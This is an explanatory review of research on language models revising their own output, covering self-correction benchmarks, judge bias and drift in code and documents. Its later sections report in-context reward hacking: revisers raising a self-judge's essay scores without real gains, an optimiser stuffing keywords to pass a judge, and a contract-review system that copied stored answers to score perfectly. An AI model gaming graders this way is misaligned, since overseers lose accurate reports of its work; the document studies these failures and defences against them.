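| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
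|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Writing a sentence that includes up to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making a program faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School maths problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The dialogue scores add up to 100 for every model, so they are apparently the shares of head-to-head comparisons that each version won. Two equally good versions would have scored 50 each. Winning three comparisons in four is still a large advantage, while the improvement in maths is close to zero.

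Madaan and colleagues traced the maths result to the feedback. For 94% of its maths solutions, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated whether the answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points. A wrong step in a calculation can look just like a right one, which makes it harder to spot than a concept missing from a finished sentence. Similarly, the bank's assistant could detect an account number in its own reply, but it would need the price list to detect a wrong fee.

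Feedback made more difference on some tasks than on others. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. For making programs faster, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

### Taking the correct answers out of the loop

Other early experiments did report large gains on reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that two of these had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. They reran the method with and without that help, for up to two rounds, on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge:

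| Model and test | First answer | Stopping once the answer is right | Model decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

As in Arimbur's repair loop, accuracy could not fall when the loop stopped at the right answer. On a multiple-choice test, each further round also gives the model another chance to pick the right option. Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 lost almost half of its accuracy on CommonsenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look somewhat relevant, and that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards one of them.

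The evidence of harm is much stronger for some models than for others. Llama 2 70B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5%, depending on the wording of the request. GPT-4 Turbo's fell by 0.5 to 1.5 points, a difference of one to three questions out of the 200 in its sample that could easily be chance.

Huang and colleagues also found that in one of Self-Refine's successes, the task of writing a sentence with up to 30 concepts, the feedback prompt contained task instructions that the first prompt lacked. When they reran the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. With fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1. A developer who finds that self-checking helps should therefore try moving the check's instructions into the original request before adding a second pass.

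"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also tests debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K after two rounds and nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

The paper's title is too sweeping as a general rule. As an earlier section described, Yang and colleagues raised Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K by 7 points in 2024 by asking it each question again. More recent work has measured how often self-checking corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones, and has tried to improve that balance by changing how models write, locate errors or are trained.

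### Thought-ICS: restarting from the first wrong step

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, published in February 2026, introduced a method called Thought-ICS (for "Iterative Correction Sampling of Thoughts"). It works like this:

1. The model writes its solution one step at a time. Each prompt asks for a single observation, calculation or deduction.
2. The model judges whether the finished solution is right. If it says yes, the loop ends.
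3. Otherwise, the model reads its numbered steps and names the first wrong one.
4. The software deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the steps that remain. The loop then returns to the judgement in step 2.

Thought-ICS resembles the backtracking methods for safety but needs no special training. In one example, a model had to calculate how fast particles must travel for two thirds of them to survive the trip to a detector. It picked step 10 as the source of its wrong answer, restarted from step 9 and got the same answer. It then picked step 6, where it had set up an inequality backwards. Restarting from step 5, it used the correct decay law and got the right answer.

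The researchers tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS (OpenAI's open-weight line) families. The six benchmarks covered competition maths, word problems, everyday knowledge and graduate-level science. They used 100 problems from each benchmark except one maths contest, which had 40.

To see how well models locate their errors, the researchers took solutions known to be wrong and asked three stronger models to find the first mistake. The tested models cut back far enough to remove that mistake in about 60 to 80% of cases, compared with 30 to 45% when they had written their reasoning as continuous text. Restarting from error-free steps made success two to four times as likely, but this was a gain of only about 5 percentage points per attempt, because most restarts failed either way. The stronger models' judgments are an imperfect reference, since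 all three agreed on only 51% of solutions.

When researchers used the answer key to choose which solutions to correct, accuracy rose by 20 to 40 points over ordinary reasoning. Some of that gain comes from the multiple-choice format. Llama's 3B model went from 20% to 63% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but ten random guesses among four options would include the right one 94% of the time.

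### What the model's own check fixes and breaks

Without the answer key, the model must decide which solutions to revise. With one self-check per iteration, recall was 68.3% and specificity was 66.9%. Over whole runs, Thought-ICS made 10.9% of the initially correct answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong ones.

These two percentages have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the change in accuracy. If 500 of 1,000 first answers are right, the loop breaks about 55 and fixes 31. If only 300 are right, it breaks about 33 and fixes 43. By the break-even rule from the section on probability models, gains and losses cancel out when the share of right first answers is

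6.2 / (6.2 + 10.9) ≈ 36%.

The researchers also tried taking nine judgements per iteration and varying how many had to be negative before the loop reopened an answer:

| Reopen the answer if | Recall | Specificity | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single judgement is negative | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% | 36% |
| Any of nine is negative | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% | 27% |
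| Most of nine are negative | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 33% |
| All nine are negative | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 37% |

A majority vote of nine judgements was hardly more accurate than a single judgement, which suggests that the model tends to repeat the same mistake. Requiring all nine to agree made the loop act less often but left the break-even point almost unchanged. A developer can use this stricter rule to limit the damage from a loop that does more harm than good, but not to make the loop beneficial overall.

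The 36% figure averages very different models and tests, so it is a poor guide to any one of them. On the AIME maths competition, first answers averaged 33% accuracy, slightly below break-even, yet accuracy fell to about 26% after self-correction. On MathQA, a set of word problems, self-correction raised average accuracy from 70% to 72%. Most of the AIME loss came from the two GPT-OSS models, which fell from 61% to 30% and from 65% to 46%.

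### Restoring the first answer

Thought-ICS can end in three ways, with very different results:

| How the run ended | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepted an answer | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| The model rejected the answer but found no wrong step | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| The loop ran out of iterations | 77.4% | 5.4% |

Nearly all the damage occurred in runs that ended without an accepted answer. In those runs, the model had not accepted the last version, so there is little reason to prefer it to the first. The researchers therefore changed the rule so that the system returns the first answer unless the model has accepted a later one. This gives up the few fixes in the bottom two rows but avoids the much larger losses.

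The new rule improved average accuracy by about 7 points for each of the two GPT-OSS models and by less than 1 point for the other six. The researchers chose it after seeing the results on these benchmarks, so it still needs testing on new problems. It also suits questions with a single answer better than flagged drafts in a production loop, where the system cannot restore a first draft that contains an account number.

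### Does the check get worse with repetition?

The researchers report that specificity collapses over the iterations, meaning that models increasingly fail to recognise right answers. But they grouped problems by the iteration at which the run ended. A run ends as soon as the model accepts a right answer, so the right answers in the later groups are mostly ones the model tends to reject.

A check that never changes would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model checks 100 right answers, 80 easy and 20 hard, and wrongly rejects 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. It rejects 26, so its specificity is 74%. If those 26 answers are still right after revision, the next check rejects about 17 of them, and specificity drops to 35%. The paper's appendix confirms that problems in the later iterations are systematically harder. Repetition may also make the check worse, but separating the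 two effects would require judging the same right answers at every iteration, including those the model had already accepted.

### How much of the gain comes from correction

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* compares its final results with ordinary reasoning, in which the model writes its whole solution at once. But writing one step at a time improved the first answer before any correction took place. Averaging the published results over all eight models and six benchmarks separates the two effects:

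| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 45.6% |
| Ordinary reasoning, then Self-Refine | 46.6% |
| One step at a time, no correction | 52.2% |
| One step at a time, then self-correction | 51.5% |
| The same, restoring the first answer when no version is accepted | 53.5% |

Of the 7.9 points between the top and bottom rows, 6.6 come from how the model wrote its first answer and 1.3 from correcting it. Self-Refine gained 1.0 point over its own starting level, so the two correction methods contributed about the same. The effect of how the first answer was written is clearest for GPT-OSS 120B on AIME, where the model scored 24% with ordinary reasoning, 65% when writing step by step and 67% after correction. Part of the advantage of writing step by step may come from length, since ordinary solutions were limited to 2,048 tokens while step-by-step solutions could run to 100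 steps.

Voting is again a strong alternative. On the five benchmarks where the paper reports it, a majority vote over ten ordinary solutions averaged 48.3%, compared with 40.6% for a single ordinary solution and 49.6% for the complete Thought-ICS system. Voting helped most models but not the GPT-OSS ones, and it is harder to apply to a customer-service reply than to a numerical answer.

### Free answers and multiple choice

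All of these tests have short, checkable answers, and the form of the answer might affect how well self-checking works. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* tested six models on the same questions in two formats, open-ended and multiple-choice. One set had about 120 questions about who an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and the other had about 95 questions that invite common misconceptions. The models reviewed their previous responses up to five times.

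The paper describes rapid early gains for free answers, followed by drift, and slow, steady gains for multiple choice. Its detailed results fit that description poorly. These are the averages over the six models with the simplest prompt:

| Questions | First answer | After 1 review | After 5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, free answer | 21.3% | 22.2% | 21.7% |
| Pronouns, multiple choice | 36.5% | 35.3% | 38.2% |
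| Misconceptions, free answer | 73.3% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Misconceptions, multiple choice | 57.5% | 59.5% | 61.9% |

Scores on free answers hardly changed on average. The largest average gain, on multiple-choice questions about misconceptions, was under 5 points. Scores for individual models changed much more. Qwen2.5 3B fell from 81.1% to 68.4% on free answers about misconceptions, while Llama 3.1 8B rose from 52.6% to 64.2% on the multiple-choice version.

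A flat average can also hide large changes in the answer to a single question. When asked which church all Mexicans belong to, Llama first answered the Roman Catholic Church. It hedged in the first two reviews and answered in the third that there was no such church. In the multiple-choice version, it switched from one wrong option to another, kept that option for several rounds and chose the right one at the fifth review.

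The stability the paper reports for multiple-choice answers presumably depends on what the models were asked to do, which was only to review their responses. When Huang and colleagues told Llama 2 to report any serious problems, its multiple-choice accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 64.0% to 37.5% in one round.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and often check their work as they go. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, tested two of them, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, alongside two ordinary models. The tasks were AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, sorting words, finding a chess move that gives checkmate, and the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers to make 24.

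| Model | First answer | After one pass of Self-Refine | After one pass of Self-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 25% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 70% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 61% | 72% |

Self-Refine lowered the average score of both reasoning models, though not on every task. More than 80% of DeepSeek-R1's loss came from the Game of 24, where it changed 37 of its 83 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 5 of its 15 wrong answers. On AIME, which has only 30 problems per year, each model improved on one year's problems and did worse or the same on the other's.

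Wan and colleagues propose a method called Self-Thought. After its first answer, the model writes an abstract description of the problem, listing the variables, the constraints and the type of problem, instead of criticising that answer. It then solves the problem again using the description. This improved the average of all four models. As with Self-Refine's concept task, the description might work just as well before the first draft. The researchers tested a version that went straight from the description prompt to a final answer, and it did worse on AIME, but that version never produced a separate description for the model to use.

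Some of the drops in accuracy under competing methods look like scoring failures. With a method based on yes-or-no checklists, o3-mini's accuracy on the Game of 24 fell from 86.7% to exactly 0%. The model seems unlikely to have replaced every right answer with a wrong one, so the revised answers may have been in a form the scorer didn't accept.

Wan and colleagues began their experiments before GPT-5 was released and excluded it because of the cost of starting again. Both of their reasoning models date from early 2025, and current systems are much stronger. The results therefore show that long reasoning did not reliably prevent bad revisions in early 2025, but they don't establish how often the strongest models of late 2026 replace their own correct answers with wrong ones.

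### Are stronger models' errors harder to correct?

An earlier section mentioned the suggestion in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* that stronger models make more errors of setup, which are harder to fix than slips in calculation. The experiment used 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and three older models:

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Errors it recognised | Errors fixed in one attempt (95% interval) |
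|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% (6 to 35%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% (22 to 37%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% (20 to 34%) |

The strongest model did fix the smallest share of its errors, 5 out of 30, but its interval overlaps those of the other two models. The evidence about the kinds of error is weaker still. Each model classified its own errors, even if it had failed to recognise most of them. DeepSeek's breakdown was 44% misunderstanding the problem, 33% faulty logic and 22% calculation. No whole number out of 30 rounds to 44%, so the breakdown cannot cover all of its errors, and it could be based on as few as nine.

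Faults in the test could also produce the pattern. If the answer key were wrong for 5 of the 500 problems, those 5 would make up a sixth of DeepSeek's errors but only about 3% of GPT-3.5's, and no sound revision could fix them.

Other experiments give mixed support. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo fixed a smaller share of its GSM8K errors than Llama 3 8B did. In the Game of 24, however, o3-mini fixed 11 of its 13 errors with Self-Refine, while GPT-4o mini fixed 11 of its 60. How hard an error is to correct probably depends as much on the task as on the model's strength.

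In the same experiment, Claude recognised only 10% of its errors but fixed 29% when asked to verify and correct its solution, so some corrections seem to come from solving the problem again rather than from finding the mistake. When the models received their own guess about where the error was, Claude's fix rate fell to 12.8% and GPT-3.5's to 15.5%. DeepSeek's rose to 26.7%, contrary to the abstract's claim that these hints hurt all three models. Thought-ICS also relies on the model's own guess, but it deletes the suspect steps, whereas these models still had the whole wrong solution in their context.

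The experiment's largest omission is that it never had the models reconsider their right answers, so it measured fix rates but not break rates. By the break-even rule, a pass that fixes 16.7% of DeepSeek's errors lowers accuracy if it breaks more than about 1.1% of the model's right answers.

### Training models to correct themselves

Prompts can only draw on abilities that a model already has, so researchers have also tried training. Wan and colleagues compared their method with three models trained for self-correction. SuperCorrect learns from a larger model's solution templates and corrections, S²R uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to verify and correct its answers, and STaSC trains small models repeatedly on corrections they generated themselves. Over five rounds on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the counts were as follows:

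| Method | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCorrect | 7 | 1 | +6 |
| S²R | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| STaSC | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Self-Thought, no training | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Distil-Thought, no training | 16 | 10 | +6 |

Distil-Thought gives a small model a problem description written by a larger one. The researchers drew that description from cases the larger model had corrected successfully, so the method brings in outside information.

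Wan and colleagues say that their methods clearly beat the trained models and that SuperCorrect stays flat. But by these counts, SuperCorrect gained as many answers as Distil-Thought and more than Self-Thought, and it changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones than either. The differences are only a handful of problems, too few to rank the methods. The counts do show that training for self-correction can produce very different behaviour. S²R changed many answers to no benefit, while SuperCorrect changed few, usually for the better.

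Training a model only on corrections could teach it to change every draft it rechecks, which would be harmful in a loop with many false alarms. Yang and colleagues' version of Llama 2 7B, described earlier, also learned to keep right answers.

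## Experiments in which the score rises and quality does not

The reasoning tests in the previous section had answer keys, so the results showed when a revision spoiled a correct answer. Most replies have no answer key. Often the only measure of quality during revision is the judge's score, and the reviser works from the flaws that the same judge flags. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, revision can raise the score without improving the reply. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. "Reward" is the machine-learning term for the score a system is meant to raise, and "in-context" means that only the model's input text changes, not its weights.

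### How a loop optimises without training

Suppose that a judge's score S for a draft is the draft's real quality Q plus the judge's error E on that draft:

S = Q + E

A rewrite can raise S by raising Q or by raising E. Suppose the bank's fee check from earlier accepts any reply that mentions conditions. When it flags a reply for leaving them out, the reviser can add the true condition, which requires knowing the £1,500 figure, or just add "conditions apply", which requires no knowledge. Either sentence passes the check. The reviser can add the empty sentence without being trained to mislead or intending to, because the flag points it towards whatever the judge will accept.

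Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three ways of optimising against a faulty score: changing a model's weights, choosing the best-scoring output from several, and revising a prompt that the system keeps using. A loop that revises a single draft resembles prompt revision, though its effects end with the request. Wahi argues that how far a method moves from the model's normal behaviour does not by itself determine which method is most vulnerable, because the location of the scoring defect also matters. In the fee check, for example, choosing the best of five replies exploits the defect only if one of them happens to say "conditions apply", whereas a reviser told that conditions are missing is very likely to add that phrase.

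### Essays rewritten for a judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest experiment on in-context reward hacking, though the models it used are now obsolete. The experiment started with 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. One model served as both author and judge. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times.

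The researchers varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could read (one or three each). This gave four settings and 92 series of essays for each of two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two other kinds of judge then scored the same essays:

- A copy of the model judge read one version at a time, with no history, and its scores had no influence on the rewriting.
- 23 paid annotators, all with a humanities degree or a job teaching humanities, used the same scoring guide. Three of them scored each essay, and nobody read two versions from the same series.

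With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell for the last version. Scores from the judge that did not see the history stayed close to the human scores throughout. Pan and colleagues mostly plot these scores rather than tabulating them, so the gap is hard to measure exactly.

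GPT-3.5's judge and the humans both recorded continued improvement only in grammar. The human scores for every other quality levelled off after one rewrite or later declined. Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge are susceptible to the same shortcuts because they are the same model. But the GPT-3.5 judge without the history didn't inflate its scores, so access to the earlier versions and the judge's own earlier feedback must also have mattered.

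One of the published examples suggests how. A student describes leading a speaking team whose members failed to turn up for practice, and the judge in the loop gave these scores:

| Version | Style | Depth | Details | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| After 1 rewrite | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| After 2 rewrites | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| After 3 rewrites | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

The judge first criticized the essay for lacking vivid sensory description. The rewrite added almost none and replaced "I felt a shadow enveloping me" with a plain statement about overwhelming disappointment, but the judge praised the vivid description and raised the details score from 5 to 8. The next rewrite added two general sentences about leadership after the student's closing joke, and the depth score rose from 7 to 9. The author then returned the essay unchanged, and the judge cut its details score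 by 2 points. A judge this inconsistent could easily send back a sound draft or pass a faulty one on a second reading.

The effect of shared history is harder to interpret. The gap between the judge and humans was clear when the author and the judge could read the same number of earlier rounds, and wider with three rounds than with one. When one could read more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but with 23 essays per setting, that is weak evidence that it had disappeared. It is also unclear why unequal histories should help, since the judge still read three earlier rounds in one of those settings.

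GPT-4 inflated its scores less. The human scores lagged behind the judge's in the middle versions but were rising by the end. GPT-4 was larger than GPT-3.5 but also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Nobody appears to have repeated the essay experiment with current models.

A system should probably use one judge to write feedback and a separate judge, which hasn't seen the revision history, to make the final decision on each draft. In this experiment, a judge without the history tracked human opinion well, but it never gave the author any feedback. If its complaints guided the rewriting, the author might learn to exploit its errors too.

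A separate judge would not help when the score leaves something out. Pan and colleagues contrast their results with another team's experiment, in which models rewrote tweets to attract more engagement and the tweets also became more toxic. A loop like that also needs a toxicity check.

### Models that overrate their own rewrites

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far models overrate their own text during refinement. They define bias as the average difference between the model's score for its own output and the true score. In the translation tests, a perfect translation scores 0 and the worst possible scores −25, so a bias of 10 means that the model is 10 points too generous. One graduate student scored 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from each model before refinement and 50 after ten rounds of it:

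| Model | Bias in the first draft | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations. In one example, the Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 translated this as four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes. Its two refinements changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", but kept the mistake. The human scores for the three versions were −11, −12 and −11, while GPT-4 scored them −11, −10 and 0, which is a perfect score.

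Fluency and ease of understanding did improve steadily on an automatic measure. These gains make the problem worse for users, because a fluent mistranslation is harder to notice than a clumsy one.

Part of the growing bias comes from selection rather than favouritism, because the loop kept a rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the version before. If all eleven versions of a translation were equally good and the judge's scores varied at random around the truth, the highest-scoring version would be overrated by about 1.6 standard deviations on average, even if the judge had no preference for any of them. The same effect could explain why, when Llama 2 7B chose the best of its own translations, the bias rose from 8.75 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

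A paraphrasing test is better evidence that models favour their own style. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini reword 100 translations from a different system. Quality fell on an automatic measure that compares each translation with a human one, yet all three models rated the text more generously after rewording it. Some of the fall may only reflect wording that had moved away from the human translation.

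Accurate outside feedback worked much better. An error-marking tool with access to the human translation gave each model the location, type and severity of its errors, but not the corrections. All three models then improved over five rounds. The score for GPT-4's sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1 on the human scale. This is a best case, because a production system won't have a correct translation to compare with, but it shows that the models could fix their errors when given accurate information about them. Larger model size also helped. Llama 2 70B's bias levelled off after the fifth round, while the 7B and 13B versions kept scoring more generously.

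### Retries that converge on the grader

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on loops that ran in production for several months, mostly reviewing legal and commercial documents. These loops rewrote the prompts of working systems rather than individual replies, so a bad change could affect every later request. The loops used models released in 2026, so this is the most recent evidence of its kind, but it is one engineer's field report rather than a controlled experiment.

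In one case, a judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser (the model rewriting the prompt) found that explanations containing certain keywords were more likely to pass, so it added an instruction to open every explanation with a standard passage full of those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding defects in contracts.

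Wahi later built a loop with stronger safeguards. The optimiser proposes a change, ordinary code checks it against fixed rules, and a language model called the Teacher then reviews it. After a rejection, the optimiser receives the reason and may try again, up to three attempts in all, with the earlier objections still in its context. Wahi warns that a change accepted on the third attempt may be better or may only be better at satisfying the Teacher. The limit on attempts restricts how much the optimiser can learn about the Teacher, but it doesn't show whether an accepted change is a real improvement. Wahi doesn't compare changes accepted on the first attempt with those accepted on the third, so the size of this effect is unknown.

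Two design rules address the problem. A rejection by the coded checks stands even if the Teacher approves the change. The system also reruns its tests after applying a change and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen. Over roughly 50 rounds, Wahi counts 13 interventions:

| Reason | Interventions |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The new prompt told the system to read files or run commands | 3 |
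| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the scoring instructions | 1 |
| The system passed a test that is impossible to pass honestly | 1 |

The six changes that lowered the pass rate are the most informative. The Teacher had approved all of them, including one that cut a system's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, so reading a change was evidently much less reliable than testing it.

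The other interventions are less impressive than the total suggests. The two changes with too many examples appear to have followed the optimiser's instructions, which allowed more examples than the coded check did. The placeholder incident took place in an early prototype. According to Wahi, the automatic selection promoted the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught it. That prompt won because the judge stopped producing readable scores and the software silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything, which happened to be closer to the human average.

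The impossible test deserves wider use. Its expected answer is one that no honest analysis would produce, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. In early runs, a contract-review system scored 47 out of 47 because it had found and copied the stored answers. Without access to the files, it scored 68.1%.

Four rounds of rewriting a scoring guide for code quality did not raise the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores above the original 46.3%. Having the judge write its explanation before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. Wahi calls this the only reliable gain, but it was three more matches out of 54, and a model, not a person, supplied most of the reference scores.

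### Text that stops changing

Repeated revision can also change a text in ways nobody asked for. This accumulated change is called drift, and a system might try to tell when it has stopped by measuring how much each pass changes the text. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this by having GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine-learning conference ten times each. The model was told to improve the writing, preserve every claim and number, and leave good sentences alone. No check flagged anything, so the model had no specific fault to repair.

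Their measure is the edit distance, meaning the number of characters that have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version. With the model's usual random variation in word choice, the average change at pass t, counting from zero, was close to

Δ(t) = 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070.

The formula gives changes of about 6.6%, 3.0% and 1.6% in the first three passes. The part of each change above the 0.7% floor shrinks by about 60% per pass. Wu and colleagues call this textual relaxation, by analogy with a physical system settling into equilibrium. The fit is very close (R² = 0.99), though a curve with three adjustable numbers will fit almost any average that drops quickly and then flattens.

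They counted a text as settled once two passes in a row each changed less than 2% of the characters and less than 3% of the word count. Every abstract met this standard:

| Abstracts | Average passes before settling | Unchanged by at least one pass | Unchanged by the tenth pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, usual variation | 2.4 | 94% | 56% |
| 2025, minimal variation | 1.4 | 100% | 92% |
| 2020, minimal variation | 1.7 | 100% | 80% |

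The last two columns show that a text can come back unchanged from one pass and still change in a later one. With minimal variation, every abstract from 2025 came back unchanged at least once, yet 8% of them changed again in the tenth pass.

A text stops changing when a particular reviser, using a particular prompt, finds nothing more to revise, whether or not faults remain. The failed runs in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues often ended this way.

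Edit distance also does not measure changes in meaning. Changing £1500 to £2500 in the bank's 97-character final reply would alter 1% of the text and leave the word count the same. By the researchers' standard the reply would be settled, even though it gave the customer the wrong condition.

Wu and colleagues tested quality on 10 of the abstracts, using Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. It preferred the tenth revision every time and found no changes of meaning. Even if Gemini detects every such change, finding none in 10 texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Its preference for the tenth revision could also reflect a bias toward language-model writing, and no human experts checked the texts. The abstracts may well have improved, but the experiment does not establish that they did.

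### Security flaws that accumulate

Software offers a more objective way to look for drift, since some losses leave a recognisable flaw. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten short programs in C and Java that scanners and expert reviewers had found free of vulnerabilities. GPT-4o then "improved" each program ten times under four kinds of instruction, with no human review in between. The researchers counted these vulnerabilities:

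| Instruction | Vulnerabilities | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it faster | 124 | 37 |
| Make it better | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

The average number of vulnerabilities per program rose from 2.1 in the early passes to 6.2 in passes 8 to 10. In one program, the first pass removed a check on memory limits to gain speed, and later passes added more serious memory errors. When the prompts asked for better security, 27% of passes produced a net improvement, mostly among the first three, but the programs were still less secure after ten passes.

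The paper's main result is a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five passes. The original programs had none, so the comparison must be with a later version, presumably the first rewrite. The experiment was also small, with ten programs and one older model, and asking for new features is a different task from repairing a flagged fault. The results for "make it better" and "make it more secure" are the most relevant here because those requests resemble vague feedback in a revision loop.

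In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 24 Python and Java programs and then tested several defences. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of programs had more vulnerabilities after ten rounds than at the start. The share was between 4.2% and 10.5% with three newer models, but that range counts only serious vulnerabilities, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference is due to better models.

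Their main interest was in damage that a security scanner misses, such as the deletion of a function that validates user input. The rest of the program may contain no pattern that the scanner recognises as dangerous. They had Claude Opus 4.5 review the code before and after ten rounds by GPT-5 Nano, without giving it any part in the loop:

| Defence | Runs with more serious flaws found by the scanner | Runs with more hidden flaws |
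|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Self-Refine | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Reject changes with new scanner findings | 0% | 20.8% |
| Reject changes that fail the program's tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Reject changes that fail either | 0% | 12.5% |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% |

Selecting changes by their scanner results guaranteed a perfect scanner score but did not reduce the hidden damage. Chen and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the scanner made hidden damage more common. The percentages are consistent with 96 runs per method, which would mean 20 damaged runs with the scanner and 12 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the drop to 2 runs with the researchers' own method is much less likely to be.

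SCAFFOLD-CEGIS compares each new version with the code it replaces. Before a rewrite, the system lists the parts that protect the program, including functions with names like "validate" or "sanitize", permission checks, and any function between user input and a dangerous operation such as a database query. The new version must keep these parts, pass the program's tests, add no scanner findings, and stay within a limit on added and deleted lines. If it fails, the system sends the model a description of the failure and lets it try again. If the retries run out, the system keeps the old code.

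With this protection, the system completed only 77% of the requested improvements, whereas the unprotected loop completed all of them. The researchers removed components one at a time but did not report hidden flaws for those versions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the protected list and how much from the line limit or the tests.

The method would carry over to prose fairly directly. Before sending a reply for revision, the bank could list the reply's amounts and conditions, then reject any rewrite that drops one unless the revision instructions called for it. The list would have to leave out the flagged content, or the system would also reject rewrites for removing the account number.

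### Content lost over repeated edits

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, directly measured lost and altered content across 20 edits by each of 19 models. The documents came from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. To avoid needing a correct answer for every edit, they used pairs of instructions in which the second reverses the first. A model might split an accounting ledger into one file per expense category and then, in a new session, merge the files back in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the merged file matches the original ledger.

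For each field, the researchers wrote software that extracts the content and compares it with the original. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g has no effect. These are some of the average scores out of 100:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
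| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |

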